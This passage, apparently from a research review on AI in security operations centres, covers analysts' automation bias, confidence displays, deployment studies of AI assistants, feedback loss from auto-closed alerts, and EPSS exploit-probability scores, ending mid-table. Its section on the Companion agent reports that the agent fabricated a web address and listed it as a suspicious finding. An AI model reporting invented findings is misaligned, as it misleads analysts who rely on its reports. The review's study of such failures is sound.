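The cadets responded to stated confidence. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The labels in this experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding them brought no benefit, but doing so would be useful with a system whose labels were accurate.

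A 2025 review of explanation studies by Ziadeh and Knoche, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, also suggests that expertise helps people avoid automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found this bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the three other studies that did the same. Most of the rest used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The counts are approximate because the review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Only 12 of the 41 papers it examined tested the system's intended users.

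Bono's trial is the best available test of whether expertise protects security analysts from accepting wrong verdicts. Nearly half of the analysts accepted a false "not malicious" verdict. Expertise probably lowers the risk, but a SOC can't assume that expertise eliminates it.

### What to show, and when

Displays can give confidence in numbers or in words. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people interpret the same percentage differently. For example, 75% counts as high confidence in some studies and medium in others. None of these experiments directly compared numbers with words.

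Words are probably too coarse for triage. "High confidence that this is harmless" could describe a 1% chance of an attack or a 0.01% chance, and in the earlier example only the alert with the 1% chance is worth reviewing. Rounded numbers can hide the difference too. Zhang and colleagues' format rounded to the nearest tenth, so it would describe the model as right ten times out of ten for both alerts. "About 1 in 100 alerts like this is an attack" and "about 1 in 10,000" would show the difference. The screen could also show the review threshold, so that analysts don't have to remember that a 1% chance is high enough to review.

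Another option is to present evidence before any verdict, or without one. The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that picks out the most relevant details of a network alert. Its designers tested it on non-experts and left tests with SOC analysts for later. Analysts can't copy a verdict they haven't seen, but the choice of evidence can still steer them. If the software searched for the wrong machine name and shows an empty result, an analyst may be falsely reassured, as the language models were.

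Analysts can also record their own judgement before they see the model's. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people rely more on AI when its recommendation comes first, and that forming a view beforehand can make their reliance more appropriate and their decisions more accurate. Fregosi, Zhang, Vodrahalli, Kahn and their colleagues all had participants answer first. Their results may therefore understate automation bias in a SOC, where the model's verdict is often on the screen when the analyst opens the alert.

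Answering first takes time, and people tend to defend an answer once they have given it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%, which helps only if that confidence is justified. Kahn and colleagues' cadets rejected correct advice about 11 times as often as they followed wrong advice.

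A SOC could limit the extra work by asking analysts for a first judgement only on alerts near the review threshold and on a random sample of the rest. Those judgements would also show how many attacks analysts recognise without help (h in the review rule) and provide the data needed for human-aligned calibration.

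## Records from security operations centres that use AI

An experiment with planted errors can show whether analysts catch them, but it lasts an hour or so and the participants know it is a test. Logs from working SOCs cover months of real alerts, but they seldom record whether the analyst or the AI was right. They are therefore much better evidence of how analysts use AI than of whether it helps them catch attacks.

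### What analysts ask a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is a study of analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems around the clock. The study was a joint project with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4 during their ordinary work.

The largest share of requests, 31%, was about commands. An analyst would paste in a line of code that had run on a customer's machine and ask what it did. Another 22% were for writing or improving text, such as incident descriptions, and 11% were about scripts and search patterns. The rest covered malware, email rules, software tools and other topics.

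Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, the figure was 3%, and they came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves.

That may be true, but the set-up gave analysts little reason to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or to the internet, and the rules barred analysts from sending it confidential data. It couldn't check whether an account normally ran a certain command, so its verdict would have been of little use. Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking. GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many described the risk and suggested what to do next. The researchers categorised the questions but not the answers, so nobody knows how often this happened.

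The 45 analysts were volunteers. Of these, 34 were light users, 13 stopped within two months, and one sent about 600 queries. The ranking of the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the ten heaviest users, so it doesn't depend on a few heavy users. The study has no data on speed or accuracy, and it covers one company and a model from 2023.

### Does the work get faster?

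Microsoft used customer records to study whether Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, reduces the time taken to resolve incidents. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 adopters with 88 similar non-adopters. There was no significant effect in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month the adopters' average resolution time was about 30% lower than the comparison predicted.

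The main problem is that organisations chose whether to adopt the assistant. Matching can make the two groups alike in what Microsoft measures, but not in everything that affects speed. An organisation that buys an AI assistant may also have a new security manager, a bigger budget and more analysts, any of which could shorten its incidents. The study states that such unobserved differences rule out a firm causal conclusion. Analysts may have needed time to learn the tool, which would explain the delay until the third month, but a reorganisation that began at the same time could produce the same pattern.

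Resolution time is also an ambiguous measure, because analysts can shorten it by closing incidents without investigating them properly. A follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), therefore used reopened incidents as a measure of accuracy, since an incident closed wrongly may have to be reopened. Adopters reopened 68% fewer incidents than the comparison predicted, but without a filter applied to the data, the drop was 19% and not statistically significant. Adopters also had 23% fewer alerts per incident, which might mean that they stopped attacks earlier. The adopters in this study were also self-selected.

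Even a well-established drop in reopenings would be hard to interpret, because analysts reopen an incident only if someone notices that it was closed wrongly. Suppose analysts close 1,000 incidents, 20 of them wrongly, and their colleagues later notice a quarter of the mistakes and reopen five incidents. If AI-written summaries make the closures more persuasive, colleagues might notice only a tenth of the mistakes and reopen two incidents, so reopenings would fall by 60% with no change in accuracy.

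Direct timing avoids some of these problems, though only on a tiny scale so far. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper from February 2026, describe a pilot in a university SOC where the researchers worked as entry-level analysts. They built an AI agent that searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. Then they handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. (A ticket is the SOC's record of an alert and what the analyst concluded.)

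| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, but the times in the table give 36%. Perhaps a third of the gain in the first row probably comes from having already solved the ticket. The safest comparison uses only first attempts, which took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a similar saving of 37%. But this compares different tickets, four done by hand and four with the agent, and the people who timed the work had built the agent.

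### Keeping the default order

AI can also affect which incidents analysts see first. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that ranks the incident queue in Microsoft Defender, a security platform. Tens of thousands of organisations use it.

The system breaks each incident into components, such as the detector that raised an alert, the attack technique involved and whether the incident affects an important machine. With the settings Microsoft chose, each component adds the following to the incident's score:

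contribution = w × log((N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)) × 3f ÷ (f + 1 + s)

Here N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days across Microsoft's customers in the region, and n is the number of those incidents that contained the component. The component appears f times in this incident, and s is the incident's size relative to the average. The weight w is normally 1, but Microsoft's security researchers can set it from 0.1 to 2, mostly to reduce the influence of noisy components.

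The logarithm makes rarer components add more to the total, and the last factor limits the effect of repetition. For an incident of average size, with natural logarithms and weights of 1, a "medium severity" label that appears in half of all incidents adds 0.7 if it occurs once and 1.7 if it occurs ten times. A tag for a domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts, might appear in one incident in 1,000, in which case a single occurrence adds 6.9. The analyst sees the total, capped at 100, and the components that contributed most.

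This score is for ranking only. A score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of an attack, and the system isn't designed to separate real attacks from false positives. A team could reasonably use the score to decide what to open first, but it provides no basis for a closing threshold. Because the score depends on rarity, an intruder who sticks to common techniques gets few points. The system also ignores any component absent from its training data, although it retrains every day.

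To test the system's ranking, Microsoft had security researchers go through the queues of 1,000 organisations and pick out the most urgent incidents without seeing the system's scores. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% when sorting by severity. Without the hand-set weights, the overlap was 79.3%. Much of the advantage over a plain formula therefore comes from security researchers' opinions. Other security researchers did the grading, so shared assumptions may have raised the overlap.

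The usage records are harder to interpret. Users kept the system's order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions at 4,266 organisations. They may have trusted the order or found it good, but it was also the default, and people tend to leave defaults alone. The paper doesn't report how often users kept the previous default order. If that figure was also about 97%, the result isn't evidence for or against the new ranking. Analysts may also have kept the order without following it, since they can scroll past the first ten incidents without re-sorting. Freitas and colleagues describe the figure as evidence of adoption and not of productivity.

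They also report that analysts opened alert details 5.8% more often than under severity ordering, although no analysts worked under severity ordering in this comparison. For each organisation and day, the researchers compared the system's top ten incidents with the ten that would have led the queue if it had been sorted by severity, and counted how many on each list analysts had opened. The two lists shared about 80% of their entries. Where they differed, analysts opened the system's choices 56% more often.

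But the system's choices appeared at the top of the screen. If the two methods picked equally worthwhile incidents, and analysts opened 30% of the incidents in the first ten rows and 20% of those further down, position alone would make them open the incidents that only the system picked 50% more often, and its whole top ten 7% more often. The reported lift of 5.8% is smaller than that 7%. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Microsoft could settle it by giving randomly chosen organisations a severity-ordered queue for a few weeks.

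Even that trial would measure only clicks unless it also counted attacks. Analysts open the details of alerts that look alarming, and these can include harmless incidents that look very serious.

### What analysts keep from a draft

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a larger deployment that grew out of the university pilot. The researchers offered the agent, which they call the Companion, to analysts with at least six months' experience. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets. The Companion could read the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst always closed the ticket. The researchers kept both the Companion's draft and the analyst's final report, so they could see what each analyst had changed.

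Analysts used the draft's text on 98 tickets, word for word on 35 and in part on 63. They were more selective about its conclusions. Their verdict matched the Companion's on 72 tickets, and on 34 they deleted the action it had recommended. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
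| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In all seven outright disagreements, the Companion called the case malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The Companion was clearly wrong in one of them, where a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware also contacts such websites, and the alert mentioned one example as background, but the Companion reported that this malware was on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation against a detector's warning, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

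Many of the uncertain cases show what analysts can add. Of the 26 that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule about tunnels, which let outsiders reach a computer inside the network. Tunnels would be suspicious in a bank, but students set them up all the time. The analysts knew how common tunnels were among students, but the Companion had no way to look this up. This is a small example of the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described.

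The first row of the table shows that analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. The verdicts may all have been right, but agreement is weak evidence of that, because nearly half of the analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a wrong "not malicious" verdict. Even if the analysts' checking were perfect, 38 cases would be too few to show that the error rate is low. If 7.6% of the Companion's benign verdicts were wrong, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no errors among 38.

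Some of the Companion's failures appear only in the transcripts of its work. On 12 tickets its searches failed to identify the device, user or content involved, and the analyst supplied the missing details by hand. Twice it used a tool incorrectly, which produced a visible error. In the most worrying case it invented a web address and listed it as a suspicious finding. The address fitted the pattern in the alert and looked like a real result. The analyst discovered that it was false by asking where it had come from.

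The study treats this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But one caught error doesn't show how many others they missed, and they sent the Companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The two researchers examined every transcript and found no other fabrication, which is better evidence if they checked each claim against the search results.

Analysts hardly used the Companion for the first four weeks. Then the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, as analysts do in their own reports. In the last four weeks of the period they charted, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Analysts can easily confirm from a screenshot that a search result is real, but not that it is relevant. In the malware case, the Companion had looked up the malware named in the alert, so a screenshot of the page it consulted would have been genuine but would have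 supported the wrong conclusion.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's expression of uncertainty before filing the report. This is understandable, since they had to reach a decision and often had information the Companion lacked, but the filed report records the verdict as "benign" with no indication of doubt. A SOC that wants to check its AI's calibration later should store the original confidence separately, because closed tickets won't preserve it.

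The time savings are also uncertain. The study's estimate of 30–50% for the three main users is based mostly on their own impressions. One user estimated that a ticket took 15 minutes by hand, and closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with AI. Another estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took 20.6 minutes with AI. The measured times include interruptions and the estimates don't, so the real savings could be larger than this comparison suggests, but the estimates could also be wrong.

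### Why closed alerts teach nothing

An analyst closed every one of the university's tickets, so each has a human verdict, though the Companion may have influenced it. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that learns by imitating analysts' decisions and closes benign alerts by itself. The alerts that such a system closes have no analyst's verdict for it to learn from.

Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts of a certain type each month, and five of them are attacks. While analysts review every alert and recognise 80% of attacks, the records show four attacks a month, or 0.4%. Then the software starts closing these alerts automatically, and after six months the records show no attacks in 6,000 alerts. This is no evidence of a low attack rate, because nobody reviewed the alerts. If analysts had reviewed them, the same result would normally be good evidence that the rate was below 0.05%.

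If a team retrains its model on these records and counts every closed alert as harmless, the model learns from 30 attacks labelled as harmless and becomes more confident in its mistake. Its calibration also appears excellent, because the alerts it classifies as harmless are all recorded as harmless. Treating closed alerts as unlabelled avoids this error but leaves the team with no recent information about them.

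Customer feedback on a system's alerts can't show which threats it missed, because a missed threat produces no alert to grade. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that searches existing incidents for malicious activity that other detectors missed. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. This is a useful estimate of the agent's precision if the customers who gave grades are typical.

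Customer grades could not show how much attack activity the agent missed, so the researchers had to create cases with known answers. They took ten complex incidents, hid all the alerts from one phase of each attack and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity. With GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in the live figures, the agent found only 66% of the hidden activity, though 97% of its findings were correct.

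Older forms of suppression have the same weakness, and a mistake in them can last for years. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which exempts a harmless program or account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a given attack technique, where a mistake would presumably matter most.

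Incentives explain much of this. A noisy rule creates work immediately, while an exclusion that hides an attack creates none until the damage appears. Removing an exclusion also requires knowing why somebody added it. Many exclusions may be sound, and a public collection doesn't show what individual SOCs do with their own copies. Still, an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, in some cases just by naming a malicious file after the excluded program.

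A ranked queue can create the same blind spot even though it closes no incidents. According to Microsoft's internal measurements, organisations can face up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. If analysts work from the top, the ranking determines which incidents go unexamined, and these provide no more feedback than closed ones.

Ndichu and colleagues say that SOCs still lack an auditable way to feed outcomes back into detection settings without causing suppression to drift or giving attackers blind spots to exploit.

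### How random audits restore the feedback

Analysts can supply the missing labels by auditing a random sample of closed alerts. If the SOC audits 2% of its closures, each audited alert represents 50. Suppose the software closes 50,000 alerts in a quarter, and analysts audit 1,000 and find two attacks. The best estimate is that the closures include 100 recognisable attacks, or 125 attacks in total if the auditors recognise only 80% of them. Because the audit found only two, the result is consistent with anything from about 12 to 360 attacks, before allowing for those the auditors missed. When the team retrains or recalibrates the model, it can give each audited alert a weight of 50 so that the sample also represents the closed alerts nobody reviewed.

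In Tsegai and colleagues' test, their system AIDA dismissed about 1,017 alerts, seven of which belonged to the attack. An analyst who audited 100 of the dismissals at random, and recognised every attack alert, would still have a 48% chance of finding none of the seven. Checking 300 would cut that chance to 9%. Attacks were unusually common in that test, and a SOC that wants to rule out a very low miss rate needs a sample in the thousands, as the earlier calculation showed.

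The SOC should mix the audited alerts into the normal queue without a label, as with the cleared phishing emails. It also has to draw the sample before it deletes the logs that an investigation would need.

The SOC can audit exclusions similarly, by running a rule without them on a few randomly chosen days and having analysts review a sample of the extra alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with exclusions that cover a lot of activity and that an attacker could easily satisfy. When the team learns of an attack some other way, it should also trace the attack back and count how many of the resulting alerts the software had closed. That count is biased towards attacks that someone eventually noticed, but it takes little work and can reveal a bad rule long before a random sample includes one of its mistakes.

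## Exploitation probabilities for software flaws

The widely used Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes free daily scores for every known flaw, and security teams use them to decide which flaws to patch first. Outsiders can later look up which flaws attackers used, which makes these scores a better test of calibration than closed alerts, which rarely show whether a model's confidence was right.

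### What the score predicts

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 of the system. Its record of past exploitation came from intrusion detectors and decoy computers around the world, which logged attempts against 12,243 flaws in six and a half years. An attempt counts as exploitation even if it fails or the target never had the flaw.

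The model had 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including its age, the maker of the affected product, words in the flaw's description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. Published exploit code was the most influential kind of input. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

Most teams are more used to severity scores than to exploitation probabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on technical characteristics, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage an attack could do. The score doesn't predict whether anyone will attack, so a flaw in an obscure program can score 9.8 and never attract an attacker.

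### Patching by severity and by probability

In this field, coverage (recall) is the share of exploited flaws that a team patches. Efficiency (precision) is the share of patched flaws that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all flaws that the team patches.

Version 5 of EPSS replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which maintains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* a ranking score of 0.633 for version 5, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. These scores can't be converted into coverage at a given effort, so the example below uses version 4. Its first two rows come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

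| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything with a severity of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Patch the highest EPSS scores | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| Patch the highest severity scores | 6% | about 19% | roughly 10% |

The third row is an estimate based on Empirical Security's *Performance*, which covers January to May 2026. A severity threshold of 9.9 gave 9.5% coverage for 2.3% effort, and a threshold of 9.8 gave 30% coverage for 10% effort. A team with 6% effort could patch all the flaws at 9.9 or above and about half of those at 9.8, for about 19% coverage. Prioritizing by EPSS covers about four times as many exploited flaws for the same effort, though the comparison is approximate because the periods differ.

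These figures come from the model's own developers. An independent test by Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), reported in *Ties at the Top*, produced less favourable results. They took flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% by each method. They then counted how many of these were added within the next 180 days to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which is kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They repeated the test on flaws from early 2026.

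| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by severity | Possible range for severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3–9 |
| January–March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |

The range exists because so many flaws share a severity score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8 for 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list. The researchers put the oldest first, but another way of breaking the tie would have caught a different number. EPSS clearly did better in 2025. The 2026 result could favor either method, and 11 flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion.

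The independent test is closer than the developers' figures to the decision a team faces with a new flaw. The developers' figures cover all published flaws, including old ones that attackers use routinely, which are presumably easier to predict. But CISA's catalogue is a narrow measure of success. It held 1,228 flaws in December 2024, while EPSS's data partners see attempts against about 12,000 a month. Some of the EPSS choices counted as wrong may have been flaws that attackers exploited but CISA never listed.

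### Are the probabilities calibrated?

The best direct evidence on EPSS's calibration is for version 3. Jacobs and colleagues scored all known flaws on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the next 30 days of sensor records. The points on a reliability diagram lay close to the diagonal, and the Brier score was 0.0162, which they call very low. Sensors detected attempts against about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% probability would have scored about 0.04, much worse than EPSS. Some of that improvement, though, comes from good ranking rather than calibration.

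The diagram is least informative at low scores, where most flaws are. About 93% of flaws scored below 8.8%, so nearly all would fall into the first of ten equal bins. The published coverage implies that roughly 0.8% of these low-scoring flaws saw exploitation attempts. The diagram can't show whether flaws scored at 0.05% actually saw attempts at a rate of one in 2,000.

The change to version 5 suggests that low scores deserve some suspicion. In cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a record of one flaw's daily scores, the probability rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day of the switch. This is only one example. Empirical Security says it refined the calibration in version 5, but it published no before-and-after measurement.

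Small errors add up when a team combines scores, which Jacobs and colleagues recommend as a use for calibrated probabilities. If a server has 100 flaws and their chances of exploitation are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one of them somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^100

With a p of 0.04% for every flaw, the answer is 4%. With 0.71%, it is 51%.

A new version can also change how much patching a fixed threshold requires. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of versions 3 and 4, attributes such a shift mainly to the addition of flaws used by malware and ransomware. Both versions could be calibrated, each to its own definition of exploitation, but a team that patches every flaw above 1% would still have to check after each update what that threshold covers.

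### What the sensors don't see

EPSS is trained on incomplete observations of exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sensors detect only attacks that match an existing signature. The sensors are also mainly at the edge of networks, where they are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. Only 53% of the flaws then in CISA's catalogue showed any activity in the December 2022 test. Attackers may not have exploited the others that month, or the sensors may have missed the attacks.

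The developers reply that their data represent mass exploitation well, and version 4 added detections from individual computers. This argument is reasonable for a company mainly worried about criminals who scan the whole internet, but much weaker for a defence ministry, whose most dangerous opponents may use a flaw only a few times. A low score may reflect little more than a lack of evidence about such attacks.

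### What the score leaves out about the reader's own network

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues note in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) that EPSS doesn't account for an organisation's defences or the damage an attack would do. A score of 60% means a 60% chance that someone, somewhere in the world, will try to exploit the flaw, so a team can't use it directly as p in the review rule.

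Suppose one flaw has a score of 60% but sits on an isolated test machine. If attackers use the flaw, the chance that they break into that machine is one in 10,000, and the loss would be $50,000. Another flaw scores only 5% but affects a public payment server, where the chance is one in 100 and the loss $2 million. The expected monthly losses are

- test machine: 0.6 × 0.0001 × $50,000 = $3
- payment server: 0.05 × 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $1,000

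The payment server comes first by a wide margin. But nobody publishes the probability of a break-in at a particular company, and few companies could estimate it well.

US government policy sorts flaws into categories instead of estimating the probability of exploitation. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. FedRAMP (2026), the government's cloud security programme, lists the order's four ranking criteria as public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and technical impact. Public exposure depends on the agency's own network, which EPSS has no data on.

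### Does the score rise too late?

*EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) studied 22 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in EPSS was 121 times larger after listing than before, and all 22 scores jumped two days after listing. Netzer concludes that EPSS mostly confirms exploitation that is already public. Netzer works for Nucleus Security, which sells its own threat rating.

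The jump is unsurprising, since a CISA listing was one of the inputs to version 3 and probably remained one. The score may still be useful before a listing. In the 2025 test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA listed later, while a random 5% would have included two on average. One of the flaws they describe, CVE-2025-68613, rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days, and CISA listed it 52 days after that.

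Still, EPSS missed 24 of the 40. The lead time is also uncertain, because attacks can begin long before a flaw is listed, as they did for eight of the 22 flaws Netzer examined. A team that waits for a high score before patching will sometimes be too late.

A related objection is that nobody needs a forecast for a flaw that attackers are already using. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* concedes the point but adds that exploitation can stop for months and resume without warning. The company makes this argument while promoting a paid model that includes live sensor data.

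### Estimating past exploitation

If catalogues of exploited flaws are incomplete, old EPSS scores might help to find what they lack. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a proposal published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combine a flaw's past scores into the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. Apart from an adjustment for an unfinished final period, the calculation is

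LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the EPSS score at the start of a successive 30-day period. A flaw that scored 2% in each of 12 periods gets 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. Mell and Spring suggest that even a cut-off of 20% would leave a manageable list to investigate. For deciding what to patch, they propose taking the highest of three numbers: the current EPSS score, the LEV probability, and 1 if the flaw is in a catalogue. They acknowledge that this changes the goal, since a flaw that attackers abandoned years ago would still get a 1.

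The formula treats each period as independent, which may be badly wrong. If 100 flaws each have an EPSS score of 2% and attackers exploit two of them at random each month, about 22 will have been exploited after a year, since some will be picked more than once. If attackers exploit the same two every month, only those two will have been exploited. EPSS would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, but LEV would be right only in the first. Mell and Spring say the method's margin of error is unknown, and they asked companies with exploitation records to help measure it.

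They also argue that EPSS scores are too low for previously exploited flaws because the model ignores past exploitation. This seems inconsistent with version 3, which used CISA listings as an input because past attacks might predict future ones. But the model probably does leave out the sensors' own records, so it may underrate exploited flaws that are not on any public list.

### More flaws than people can check

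All of these methods ration human attention, which became much scarcer in 2026 relative to the number of new flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, had counted 100,222 new flaws by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The rise seems to have accelerated sharply. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, recorded 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. If the counts are comparable, the rate since then has been roughly 16,000 a month.

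VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in reported flaws to people searching for them with AI. Cornelißen reports that Glasswing, a search programme run by the AI company Anthropic, accounts for little of it, since VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws by 9 November. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for flaws, so part of the longer-term growth comes from changes in record-keeping.

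VulnCheck estimates that a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, are exploited. At that rate, about 1,400 of this year's flaws would be exploited, roughly twice last year's figure of about 670. FIRST gave a more reassuring assessment in the middle of the year, SecurityBrief US reports. It found that flaws in CISA's catalogue or with an EPSS score above 10% were not increasing as fast as the total, and concluded that teams using such measures need not hire in proportion to the overall increase.

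That conclusion applies to the teams that install patches. The maintainers who write the patches have to examine every plausible report, including those about flaws that no attacker will ever use. They must reproduce the problem, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else.

AI also makes the evidence that EPSS relies on less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the previous year's total. Fake AI-written exploits have become common for prominent flaws, and many other submissions contain no exploit code. If EPSS counts these as working exploits, it will overestimate the chance that the flaws will be exploited. Version 5 has a better classifier for exploit code, which should help until the fakes become harder to detect.

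A team that could examine 10% of new flaws in 2025 can examine only about 5% with the same staff in 2026. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 test, a team that made that cut and chose flaws by EPSS would have caught 16 of the 40 later-listed flaws instead of 20. A team that chose by severity score would have caught five instead of nine.

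## Interviews and surveys of security staff

Security analysts have complained for years about having too many alerts to check. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. When asked whether their tools frequently miss attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts are poorly placed to judge this because, although they see every false positive, they learn of a missed attack only if someone discovers it later.

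### Correct alarms that nobody needs

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers, so the tools were wrong less often than the 99% figure suggests. One interviewee used that term for alarms that are correct but that the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore. For example, many companies knowingly run old versions of Java, and each one sets off a correct alarm about a vulnerable program. Some interviewees separated benign triggers from false alarms, in which the tool reports something that didn't happen. One rule looked for the database command "drop table" and went off whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture with a similar name.

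Records from the large SOC where only 0.01% of alerts were related to true attacks support the distinction. Benign triggers made up 49% of its alerts and failed attack attempts another 27%, so a detector that made no technical mistakes would still have raised about three-quarters of the alerts. Reducing them requires knowledge of the organisation, which is another example of the semantic gap.

In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, by contrast, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) had found that their participants did not see false positives as a major problem. The participants were more concerned about organisational problems, including disagreements between managers, who focused on metrics, and analysts, who wanted tools they could use easily.

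Different definitions may explain much of the conflict. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms can honestly say false positives are not the problem, even if most alarms waste time. The workplaces may also have differed. Five of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited served outside customers, and some interviewees said analysts in such SOCs forward every suspicious alarm because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. Both studies are too small to show how common either view is.

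*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) also shows the mismatch between managers and analysts. In this survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 59% of 69 security leaders said that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of 444 practitioners. The two groups don't necessarily work for the same organisations, so some of the gap may come from differences between employers.

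### Help with triage, but not automatic decisions

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were analysts, engineers, managers, security chiefs and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. They listed possible uses for the models, rated each for impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design.

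Participants rated writing reports and summarising threat news as useful and feasible. They also thought a model could help with triage, especially if it had records of past alerts, but a majority wanted assistance rather than automation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. About half of the participants blamed such errors on missing context rather than the model itself. They may be right, but their expertise is in security, and several admitted that they don't understand how language models work.

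Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation, which matters a lot here:

| Subject | Experience | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
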